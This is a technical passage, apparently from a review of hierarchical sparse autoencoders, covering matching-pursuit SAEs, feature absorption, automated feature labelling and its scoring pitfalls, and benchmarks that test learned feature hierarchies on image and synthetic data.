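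Costa and colleagues connect the method to Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the refinement that turns "animal" into "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if features from different levels are perpendicular but features from the same level may overlap. Most SAEs assume that nearly all features are close to perpendicular, which doesn't suit similar features at the same level, such as "dog" and "wolf".

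Matching pursuit produces something related. After each step, the remainder is exactly perpendicular to the feature just chosen, because

$$\mathbf{d} \cdot \big(\mathbf{r} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}\big) = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r} = 0 .$$

This makes the next feature more likely to represent something different, but it doesn't guarantee a hierarchy. The next feature's direction needn't be perpendicular to the last one, and "wolf" could still have been chosen in step 2 if there had been no snow feature. The remainder is also guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent choice, although Costa and colleagues found that remainders were nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices in practice. The order of selection depends on how much of the activation a feature explains, not on how broad it is, so "snow" came after "dog" even though it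 isn't a kind of dog.

Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on artificial data built from a tree like the one in Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment, with 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each. They varied how similar the siblings' directions were. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it, but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. The MP-SAE recovered every direction when the similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the similarities only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels separate but did not recover the similarity between siblings.

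However, the conditions suited the MP-SAE. The dictionary had exactly as many features as the data, and the true directions fitted into the space without superposition. The MP-SAE could also keep adding features until the remainder was very small, while the other designs had to meet a target of 1.36 active features on average.

On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the MP-SAE explained more variance than other designs at the same sparsity. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping directions overall, but the features that fired together overlapped less. With CLIP, ordinary SAEs learned mostly separate features for images and captions, while many of the MP-SAE's features responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text, and the remainder contains the shared meaning.

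### Better reconstruction, worse features

Later tests on language models were much less favourable. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) tested MP-SAEs on more than 140 sparse probing datasets. The MP-SAEs scored clearly below traditional SAEs, whether the classifier could use one feature or 16. They also seemed very prone to absorption, the problem that a method for hierarchies should reduce. This agrees with the GPT-2 tests in *Tree SAE*, where MP-SAEs did worst on splitting and absorption, and their features became harder to interpret as L0 rose.

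The selection rule may be part of the cause. Suppose a dictionary contains clean parent and child directions, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, as well as a merged feature along $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. On the activation $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the clean features score 1 each and the merged one scores 1.41. Matching pursuit picks the merged feature, which leaves no residual, so the parent feature does not activate. In the toy tree, the strengths of parent and child varied separately and the dictionary had no spare features, so merging offered less benefit.

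Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, looked for the cause using artificial data that resemble a language model's activations more closely. The artificial activations have 768 coordinates and combine 16,384 true features, of which 10,880 belong to trees. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, since real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of properties in a model. MP-SAEs explained the most variance, but their directions matched the true ones poorly and their features were poor detectors. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best features. This ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the depth of the hierarchy or the correlations between features.

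Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of coordinates from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of true features. With fewer coordinates, the true directions overlap more, and every design except the MP-SAEs reconstructed the data less well. The MP-SAEs explained more variance but matched the true directions less well. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps. When the dictionary has no feature for something in the remainder, the encoder can reduce the error by using an unrelated feature that happens to point partly in the same direction.

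This weakens Costa and colleagues' argument that the better reconstruction is indirect evidence that MP-SAEs find features no single linear projection could detect. Every true feature in the artificial data is an ordinary direction, yet MP-SAEs also reconstructed those data best, without finding the features. The tests on language models don't address the separate evidence from MP-SAEs' success in matching images with captions.

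The encoder is also slow, because it searches the dictionary again for every feature it selects. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still matches features to their own decoder directions, but scores them all at once, as in the first step of matching pursuit. This takes no more computation than a TopK SAE, but it omits the correction that kept "wolf" out of the dog photograph.

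## Labelling features and their hierarchy with concepts

Training an SAE produces numbered directions, and in some designs links between them, but does not name them. Someone has to find out, for example, that feature 1902 responds to time and feature 2357 to days. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but *DECODE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automated labelling, gives the typical dictionary size as 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels and other language models to test them.

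### From examples to a scored description

Bills and colleagues (2023) developed the method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One model read text on which a neuron fired and wrote an explanation. Another used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically interpreting millions of features in large language models*, introduced yes-or-no tests that need less compute. Many current pipelines use these tests.

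A protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the steps in a recent form:

1. Record where the feature fires in about 500,000 tokens of text, and set aside as much text from other articles for the test.
2. Choose up to ten excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly, plus five from each quartile of its nonzero activations.
3. Ask a language model to describe the feature in one sentence.
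4. Give another model the description and a test excerpt, and ask whether the feature fires there. The test uses up to 50 excerpts on which it fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
5. Compare the answers with the feature's real activations.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that the testing model rates a random excerpt where the feature fires above a random one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. In SAEBench and *DLM-Scope* (2026), one model both writes and tests the descriptions.

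van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four kinds of test:

| Test | What the testing model does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature fires in an excerpt |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description |
| Purity | Rates how well excerpts fit the concept, to check whether the best fits have the highest activations |

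Other pipelines evaluate labels differently. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly a feature fires, asks for a label of at most 20 words, and has a model predict the group of each new document. This tests whether the label explains the difference between weak and strong firing. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o describes each feature from its strongest examples and grades it with a rubric, which the researchers checked against human annotators. This grade measures how coherent the examples look, but doesn't test the description on new text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated descriptions only as hypotheses.

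### When the strongest examples make a broad feature look narrow

Suppose a punctuation feature fires equally often on semicolons, colons, commas and full stops, but most strongly on semicolons. Its ten strongest examples are then all semicolons, and a model that sees only those will probably write "semicolons". Whether the test exposes the mistake depends on which firing excerpts it includes. A simple score for yes-or-no answers is the balanced accuracy,

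$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of firing excerpts accepted} + \text{share of silent excerpts rejected}) .$$

If the silent excerpts contain no punctuation, the two possible descriptions score as follows:

| Description | Tested on the strongest firings | Tested on firings of all strengths |
|---|---|---|
| "Semicolons" | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| "Punctuation" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A test that uses only a feature's strongest firings can't distinguish a broad feature from a narrow one. The detection test of van der Ben and colleagues has this weakness because it compares the strongest examples with random ones where the feature doesn't fire. Karvonen and colleagues sample examples across a range of firing strengths, both to write the description and to test it.

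Including weak firings can also make a label too vague. The time feature discussed in *Tree SAE* responds weakly to "Republican" and "Democrat", and a model given those words among its examples may write something vaguer than "time". How weak a firing to include depends on whether one judges weak firings to be part of a feature's meaning or just interference.

### A "female names" feature that misses "Lily"

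Bussmann and colleagues give "all female names except Lily" as an example of a feature with a hole. Its label could be scored on a hypothetical test text of 100,000 tokens that contains 1,000 female names, 200 of which are "Lily". The feature fires only on the other 800 names.

Precision and recall depend on which way one reads the label:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the feature detect female names? | 800/800 = 1.0 | 800/1,000 = 0.8 |
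| How well does "female names" predict the feature's firing? | 800/1,000 = 0.8 | 800/800 = 1.0 |

The same 200 tokens are misses in one row and false alarms in the other. F1 is 0.89 in both rows, so it doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

An ordinary detection test would almost certainly miss the problem. All the firing excerpts fit the description, and only 200 of the 99,200 silent tokens are "Lily". The balanced accuracy over the whole text is therefore 0.999. A random sample of 50 silent tokens has a 90% chance of containing no "Lily".

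Harder negatives, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses, would reveal the hole. These are excerpts where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The "Lily" feature probably has a similar direction, because it has absorbed part of the direction for female names. If half of these excerpts contained "Lily", the balanced accuracy of "female names" would fall to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0.5) = 0.75$.

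The description "female names other than Lily" would pass even this test. But a model can write it only if it is given examples where the feature doesn't fire as well as examples where it does, and many pipelines provide only the second kind. A perfect score would show that the description is accurate, even though the feature fails to fire on "Lily".

### Siblings with the same label

*DECODE* describes two features that fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between them. A model would probably label both "mathematical terms", and both labels would score well, since random excerpts on which the features don't fire rarely contain mathematics. If a parent and its two children all get this label, readers can't learn from the labels how the three features differ, even if the scores are high.

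Harder negatives also help when sibling features share a label. Suppose each sibling fires on a different half of the mathematical terms. If one sibling's negatives are all excerpts where the other fires, a model using the shared label will predict that the feature fires on every excerpt, and the balanced accuracy will drop to 0.5. A contrastive pipeline could go further by giving the explaining model examples from both siblings and prompting it to describe the difference.

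*CE-Bench* (2025) scores whole SAEs using two contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each feature's activation over each story and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The largest difference across all features is the SAE's contrastive score. The same procedure could test a proposed distinction between sibling features, such as algebra versus geometry, using stories that differ only in which of the two they involve. If both siblings respond equally to the two stories, the proposed distinction is wrong.

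A group of features can be labelled from its members, as in the meta-SAE descriptions of Leask and colleagues. The label can name what the features share even if no single feature fires on all of it. But if the model writes the label from the members' descriptions, any mistakes in those descriptions carry over to the label.

Automated interpretability scores are also hard to compare between levels. Karvonen and colleagues found that the scores generally rise with dictionary size in all seven designs they tested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which make the classification task easier. A feature for the word "Lily" is easier to describe and check than one for female characters. The lower scores of the small dictionaries in Luo and colleagues'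 HSAE therefore don't mean that broad features are less meaningful.

Luo and colleagues also found that, among features at the top of their trees, those with several children scored 2.49% higher on average than those with one. They propose using the number of children as a hint of how clear a feature's meaning is. But this is only a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how often their features fire.

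### Asking a model to judge parent and child

Luo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, judge 5,000 randomly chosen links from HSAE, because good labels for two features don't show that one concept belongs under the other. For each feature, they gave the model the ten excerpts with the highest activations and five more, sampled to favor stronger activations, with the activating tokens highlighted. The prompt defined a parent-child relationship as one where one feature's concept is a subset or a more specific version of the other's. The model answered yes or no and rated its confidence as high, medium or low.

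The judge works from examples and never sees a written label, so labelling errors can't mislead it, but the choice of examples can. If a punctuation feature's strongest examples are all semicolons, it will look like a copy of its semicolon child. The judge also sees the features named only as A and B and isn't asked which is the parent, so a reversed link, with "comma" above "punctuation", could count as a success.

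Near-copies could explain why HSAE's links did better than those added after training, if HSAE produces more of them and the judge accepts them. A lenient judge alone would not explain the difference, because both sets of links went through the same procedure.

To estimate how many accepted links are real, one would need the judge's error rates. Suppose it accepts 90% of true parent-child pairs and 30% of other pairs. If it accepts 60% of a dictionary's links, the share $r$ that are real follows from

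$$0.9\,r + 0.3\,(1-r) = 0.6 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 0.5 .$$

Mixing known siblings, copies and unrelated pairs in with the links would provide those error rates. Asking for the direction of each link would catch those with parent and child reversed.

The definition of a valid link also matters. Grandien and colleagues accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because a racket is a specific aspect of the sport. A judge that only accepts subsets might reject the pair, since a racket isn't a kind of tennis. Many links in Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE, such as Stanford under "Bay Area", are also of this looser kind.

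People wrote the labels on HSAE's published trees. In the science tree, a feature for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines. Under that child, one feature responds to words such as "science" and "scientists", and another to names of disciplines such as biology and physics. Luo and colleagues call these labels "over-simplifications".

In the finance tree, the parent labelled "Funding Flows and Financial Capacity" has children labelled "Funding and Awards" and "Financial Capacity". The parent's label is almost a list of its children, as one would expect if the annotator could see the whole branch. Such labels make a tree easier to read but are weak evidence that its links are right. A fairer test would be to label each feature separately and see whether other people can rebuild the tree from the labels.

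### Matching features to an existing taxonomy

A taxonomy provides concept names and the links between them in advance. *HiPACE*, for example, took its noun families from WordNet. To match features to a taxonomy, a researcher collects examples for each category, runs them through the SAE and looks for the category that best fits each feature's firing pattern.

The fit has to penalise both misses and false alarms to identify the right level. For the feature that fires on 800 female names, suppose the text contains 2,500 names in total, including 100 instances of "Mary".

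| Category | Tokens in category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 100 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Female names | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Names | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Precision can't distinguish "female names" from "names" or any broader category, because every firing of the feature falls in all of them. Recall favours categories that are too narrow. F1 is highest at the right level here, even though the feature misses some names, but if the feature missed many more, a narrower category could score higher.

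*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats concepts as sets of inputs and shows that finding the best feature for each concept can give different pairs from finding the best concept for each feature. Suppose one feature fires on 600 of the 1,000 female names and another fires on 300 of the rest, and the taxonomy has no finer category that fits either. "Female names" is then the best category for both features, but only the first is the best feature for "female names". A researcher who looks for the best feature for each category would therefore overlook the second.

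The paper proposes organising these many-to-many matches as concept lattices. A lattice orders sets by which ones contain others and, unlike a tree, allows a set to have several parents. For example, a feature for commas in French text would belong under both commas and French text.

A taxonomy has no label for a concept that its makers left out. A list of categories probably wouldn't have included "base64 strings that encode ordinary text", the concept behind one of Bricken and colleagues' features. WordNet also lacks much of what language models represent, such as the syntax of computer code.

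Labels can look hierarchical even when they give little information about the features. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with 50 features on the vectors that a recommender system had learned for fashion products. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each feature from the catalogue categories of the products that activated it most strongly. Features 0 to 21 got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", while features 36 to 49 got more specific ones, including types of women's clothing and footwear. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the features are ordered from broad to specific, which is what the nested loss is designed to produce.

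The broad labels are the weak point because "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" describes nearly everything in a fashion catalogue. A feature that fired on a random mixture of products would get the same label as a feature for fashion in general. Labelling random groups of products would show how often the broad label appears by chance. The study also doesn't test whether the labels predict firing on other products. Feature 3 breaks the pattern, since it is in the smallest nested dictionary but got a narrower label, for women's apparel.

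An intervention provides some support for the more specific labels. When Alfasi and colleagues increased the activations of six features for women's products by half, the share of such products in the recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the activations lowered it to 52%. Both changes fit the labels, but they are small, and the test covered only 50 users.

### High scores from untrained models

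If high scores indicate that an SAE has found what a model learned, they should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the real models and on copies with random weights, and scored 100 features per SAE with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that used a new random input vector each time a token appeared, scores were close to chance.

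A random transformer still gives the same word a similar activation each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. "Fires on the word span" is easy to write and easy to check. To measure how far features depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated an entropy over each feature's strongest examples,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. So the features did differ, but the fuzzing score didn't show it. High entropy isn't proof of abstraction either, because the noise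 control had consistently high entropy.

The paper first appeared as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and some readers took it as evidence against SAEs in general. Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mainly blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that all three random-model features in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another bet that features from random models are much worse than those from real models. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who had tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features, and most of the others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code.

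Heap and colleagues note that scores distinguished the random model from the trained one in that earlier experiment. They saw a similar gap in their smaller models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The later title and the replies make largely the same point, that the scores fail to measure something important. The result doesn't show that SAEs for trained models find nothing.

Detection scoring has the same problem as fuzzing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that detection scores are also high with a random GPT-2, and proposes checking whether features reappear in SAEs trained from different random starting points. Even with a trained language model, the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A label test only considers when a feature fires, so it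 can't detect that the decoder direction is nearly random.

For hierarchical SAEs, a baseline using a random model would be most informative at the broad levels. If the model's token vectors are random too, "she" and "Lily" have no more in common than any other two words, so one feature is unlikely to cover both. A feature for female words in the trained model would then be better evidence of learning than a feature for "Lily" with the same score. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomizing the rest of the model would be a stricter comparison, because those vectors may already group related words.

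### How much the score depends on the test

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how scores change when only the pipeline changes. Using SAEs for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, they varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the description. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did in all four tests and for both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone explained 59% of the variation, while the SAE design explained less than 7%.

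Average scores were much more stable than the scores of single features. Across four text collections, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection, the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance. This may be partly because many features are about equally easy to describe, so small errors can change their ranking. Either way, a single run is a poor basis for deciding which branches of a tree to trust.

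A dictionary's average score also hardly varied when Chanin repeated the SAEBench test. However, the score could not reliably distinguish four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, because it varied too much between training runs and checkpoints. Synthetic data with known features can't show whether the score measures the right thing, because those features have no meaning in language for a model to describe.

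How a test is built can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in firing excerpts and 3.6 in silent ones. A rule that was given the number of marks in the silent excerpts, but not the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 other features, a version of the rule that used only the visible marks scored 0.902 against the models' 0.844, though its advantage was unclear in a small sample from Gemma.

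Chen found no sign that the language models used the number of marks, and making the marks uninformative didn't change the average score of the model tested. The study didn't show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, but it did show that a score of 0.84 on such a test by itself is weak evidence of the quality of a description. SAEBench avoids this particular clue because its detection test uses unmarked text.

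A control with shuffled descriptions is more informative. On excerpts cut at random positions, the predictions of one scoring model, Jev, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when it used descriptions of other features, so the descriptions contained useful information. For a hierarchy, a stricter control would swap descriptions only between siblings, or between a parent and its child. If the scores hardly changed, the labels would identify the general topic but not the distinctions the tree is supposed to represent.

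## Tests of the learned hierarchies

Good labels for individual features don't show that the features form a hierarchy. Papers on hierarchical SAEs have mostly used hand-picked trees and their own measures to show this, which makes the designs hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues instead drew up a list of requirements, based partly on older research on taxonomies, and tested six designs against it.

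### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Their running example is a parent feature for tennis with children for tennis rackets and tennis serves.

| Requirement | What it means for tennis |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature matches a concept that a person can recognise |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The racket and serve features both have to do with tennis |
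| Activation implication | Whenever the racket feature fires, the tennis feature fires too |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the tennis feature is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When the tennis feature fires, one of its children often fires too |
| Conditional correlation | The tennis feature fires more strongly when its children do |

Some of these relations between features hold only on average. A photograph may clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash, and a photograph of an empty tennis court should activate the tennis feature but not the racket feature.

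Three of the measures are easy to write down. Let $f_p$ be the activation of a parent, $f_c$ the activation of one child, and $C(p)$ the set of the parent's children. Then

$$\text{activation implication} = P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0) ,$$

$$\text{refinement frequency} = P\Big(\max_{c \in C(p)} f_c > 0 \;\Big|\; f_p > 0\Big) ,$$

$$\text{conditional correlation} = \rho\Big(f_p ,\; \max_{c \in C(p)} f_c\Big) \quad \text{over inputs where some child fires.}$$

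Activation implication is P(parent | child), the probability that Luo and colleagues reported for HSAE. Activation dominance is the share of inputs with $f_p \ge f_c$ among those where both features fire. In the last formula, $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the activations and runs from −1 to 1.

Abstractness is harder to measure without labels. Grandien and colleagues use a monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images where the feature fires strongly. A feature for tennis rackets scores higher than a feature for sport because it responds to more similar images. A parent-child link passes if the child scores higher. In ImageNet's human-built class hierarchy, 94% of the links pass.

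A weakness of this proxy is that incoherent features also score low. A feature that fires on random photographs would count as extremely abstract, so it could be mistaken for the parent of almost any other feature.

### A parent that weakens as its child gets stronger

In absorption as described so far, the main problem is that the parent stops firing. The correlation measure also detects a gradual form, in which the parent keeps firing but weakens as the child gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

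Suppose four photographs contain tennis rackets, and the racket feature fires on them with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two more photographs show tennis without a racket, and the tennis feature fires on both. The measures then depend on what the tennis feature does on the four racket photographs:

| Tennis feature's activations | Implication | Dominance | Refinement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
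| 2, 3, 4, 5 (intact) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (soft absorption) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 4, 3, 0, 0 (hard absorption) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.95 |

Implication and refinement are the same in the first two rows, so a test that only records whether features fire can't detect soft absorption.

The absorption proof explains how this can happen. The child feature's decoder direction in that proof is $\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}$, which includes part of the parent direction. If the parent property has strength $a$ and the child property has strength $b$, the parent feature only has to supply the remaining $a-\delta b$, so it weakens as $b$ rises even if $a$ stays the same.

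A negative correlation can also arise without absorption. A close-up of a racket gives strong evidence for "racket" but may contain little else that suggests tennis. The true strengths of the two concepts would then move in opposite directions, and a faithful SAE would reproduce the negative correlation.

### Building a graph for SAEs that have none

An H-SAE comes with its own links, but the other five designs don't, so their links have to come from the data. Grandien and colleagues adapted a method from *CFM*. They recorded which features fire on 500,000 images and ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 of them. For every remaining pair, they computed the share of the possible child's total activation that falls on images where the possible parent also fires:

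$$w(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_p(x)>0} f_c(x)}{\sum_x f_c(x)} .$$

A parent and child feature are linked if the share of the child's total activation that falls on images where the parent also fires is at least 0.9. Strong activations count for more in this share, so the two can be linked even if the parent doesn't fire on some images where the child fires weakly. For example, if the racket feature fires at 5, 4 and 0.5 on three images and the tennis feature fires only on the first two, the share is $9/9.5 = 0.95$. The two features are linked, although the tennis feature misses a third of the images.

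Three cleaning steps follow:

1. Remove small isolated branches, meaning those whose top feature has fewer than five descendants.
2. Remove any feature whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, since such features are usually noise that is almost always on.
3. Remove a direct link if a longer path already connects the two features. If "sport" leads to "tennis" and "tennis" to "tennis racket", the link from "sport" to "tennis racket" is redundant.

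A feature can have several parents, so the learned hierarchy need not be a tree. A racket feature could belong under both "tennis" and "sports equipment".

This procedure selects pairs for high activation implication, so a high implication score afterwards says little about the SAE. It also ignores decoder directions, which *Tree SAE* uses to reject pairs that fire together without being related. (Anyone who adds such a check needs a separately trained probe for the child's concept. *Tree SAE* shows that the child's own encoder direction won't do, because training leaves it nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction.)

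### Six designs on images

The main experiments used CLIP's embeddings of captioned photographs. Each dictionary had about 6,144 features, with 64 active per image. Besides TopK, MP-SAEs and H-SAEs, Grandien and colleagues tested both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, the one with nested dictionary sizes by Bussmann and colleagues and the one with nested sparsity by Zaigrajew and colleagues. The sixth design, EWG-SAE, divides its features into separate groups and penalises the groups' activity by different amounts. These are averages over three training runs:

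| Design | Features in the graph | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 11.5% |

The plain TopK SAE does surprisingly well. About a third of its features belong to the graph, children are mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings respond to similar images. But a parent often fires without any of its children, and the activation strengths of parent and child are inconsistent.

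Nested dictionary sizes produced a smaller graph than no nesting. The smaller graph's features were mostly abstract, and their monosemanticity was close to that of random images. Child features were about as likely to be less specific than their parents as more specific.

Nested sparsity gave by far the deepest graph, and parents in it often fired with their children, which is surprising because nested sparsity rewarded absorption in the earlier 60/40 example. Near-copies may partly explain this result. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of siblings as the number of images on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The average overlap was 0.32 for nested sparsity and about 0.02 for TopK and nested sizes. Around 1,700 features, half of the graph, overlapped with their closest sibling by more than 0.5. Near-copies fire together and correlate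 well, so they improve the scores without adding levels of meaning. The pattern across levels is consistent with this explanation, since features at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the first, but there was little further change below that.

The MP-SAE left about half as much variance unexplained as the other designs, but its graph was empty. Each step removes what the previous feature explained, so similar features seldom fire together. When Grandien and colleagues linked features by masked cosine similarity instead, they got a graph of about 500 features, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of the links. A parent fired on only 12% of the inputs that activated its child.

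The gate in the H-SAE makes children fire with their parents, but here the parent-child links had almost no meaning. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either. The children were usually less coherent than their parents, so they counted as more abstract.

That result may be due more to the small size of this H-SAE than to the design. With 32 of 361 broad features active per image, the average broad feature fires on 9% of all images. In a text H-SAE with 16,384 broad features, the figure is 0.2%. Few visual concepts occur in 9% of photographs, so these broad features probably mix several concepts. The failure on images therefore doesn't contradict the sensible families that Muchane and colleagues found in Gemma.

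For soft absorption, the average correlation between parents and children was above zero in every design, though each design also had many parents with a negative correlation. So soft absorption is common, but a typical parent doesn't show it.

Grandien and colleagues also checked whether features that respond to similar images tend to share a parent. The correlation was weak for every method, at 0.25 for nested sparsity, 0.22 for nested sizes, 0.19 for TopK, 0.08 for the H-SAE and 0.02 for the EWG-SAE.

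The examples are as mixed as the scores. One tree puts chickens under birds, with hens, roosters and eggs below them, but it also includes angels, probably because of their wings. Another groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and their captions share that word. In a worse case, a feature for birds in flight has child features for the moon and for plants.

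The main patterns were the same for DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that processes both images and text. Grandien and colleagues conclude that how an SAE is trained matters more than which model it analyses. They also suggest that consistent hierarchies may need less sparsity. This agrees with Peng and colleagues, who found that allowing more features to be active at once prevented the temporary loss of broad ones.

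### Artificial data with a known hierarchy

For real images, researchers can't compare a learned tree with the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested MP-SAEs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data that comes with a record of each true feature's direction, firings and parent. The way the program generates this data determines what it can show about hierarchies.

The program makes each activation as follows:

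1. It decides which of the 16,384 true features fire. The most common has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some features are weakly correlated.
2. It switches off every feature whose parent is off. If several siblings are still on, it keeps one at random.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5. It then multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average. If "dog" fires at 6 instead of its usual 5, a "corgi" strength of 4 becomes 4.8.
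4. It adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, and a fixed offset.

Each of the 128 trees has three levels below the root, and each parent has four children, so a tree has $1+4+16+64 = 85$ features. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. On average, 34 features are active at once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well its firing detected that true feature. Matryoshka SAEs with nested sizes did best, reaching an F1 of about 0.88 at their best L0, followed by JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which were nearly equal. Raising L0 made all the SAEs miss fewer cases but give more false alarms, as with the first-letter features in Gemma.

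An SAE could reconstruct the data well without finding the right features, even though every property in the data is a single direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same result in a simpler synthetic test.

An F1 of 0.88 still leaves most of the hierarchy unaccounted for, because the score is averaged over the SAE's own features, and the SAE has only a quarter as many features as the data. True features missing from the dictionary don't lower the score. The benchmark also doesn't measure links between features. A dictionary with accurate features for "dog" and "corgi" would get full marks for both, even if nothing in the SAE showed that "corgi" belongs under "dog". The comparison also leaves out all the designs with built-in links.

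The same data could show whether an SAE itself causes a parent feature to weaken as its child gets stronger, which the image tests leave open. In this data, a child's true strength rises with its parent's, so a negative correlation between the learned features would come from the SAE.

Peng and colleagues argued that broad features survive splitting when the strengths of parent and child vary separately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let strengths vary much more, every SAE design matched the true directions better, and L1 SAEs matched them best. But every design became worse at detecting when features were active, as measured by F1, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

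### Which level is useful for making a model forget

If a dictionary has several levels, a user has to choose which level to use. The unlearning study by Hatua and colleagues gives some evidence about that choice, although it used separate, ordinary SAEs of different sizes.

A feature's specificity to an invented author was measured as the difference between its average activation on questions about that author and its average on questions about other authors. The 50 to 500 most specific features were then weakened while the model answered, by up to 98% for the most specific one.

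Selectivity, the rise in loss on the target author relative to the rise on the others, didn't increase evenly with dictionary size. In GPT-2 Large, it was about 1.1 with both 4,000 and 8,000 features, so loss rose about equally for all authors. With 16,000 features, it rose to 4.32. In GPT-2 Medium, selectivity rose from 2.55 with the smallest dictionary to 3.48 with the largest, though the margin of error at the largest was wide. In GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly.

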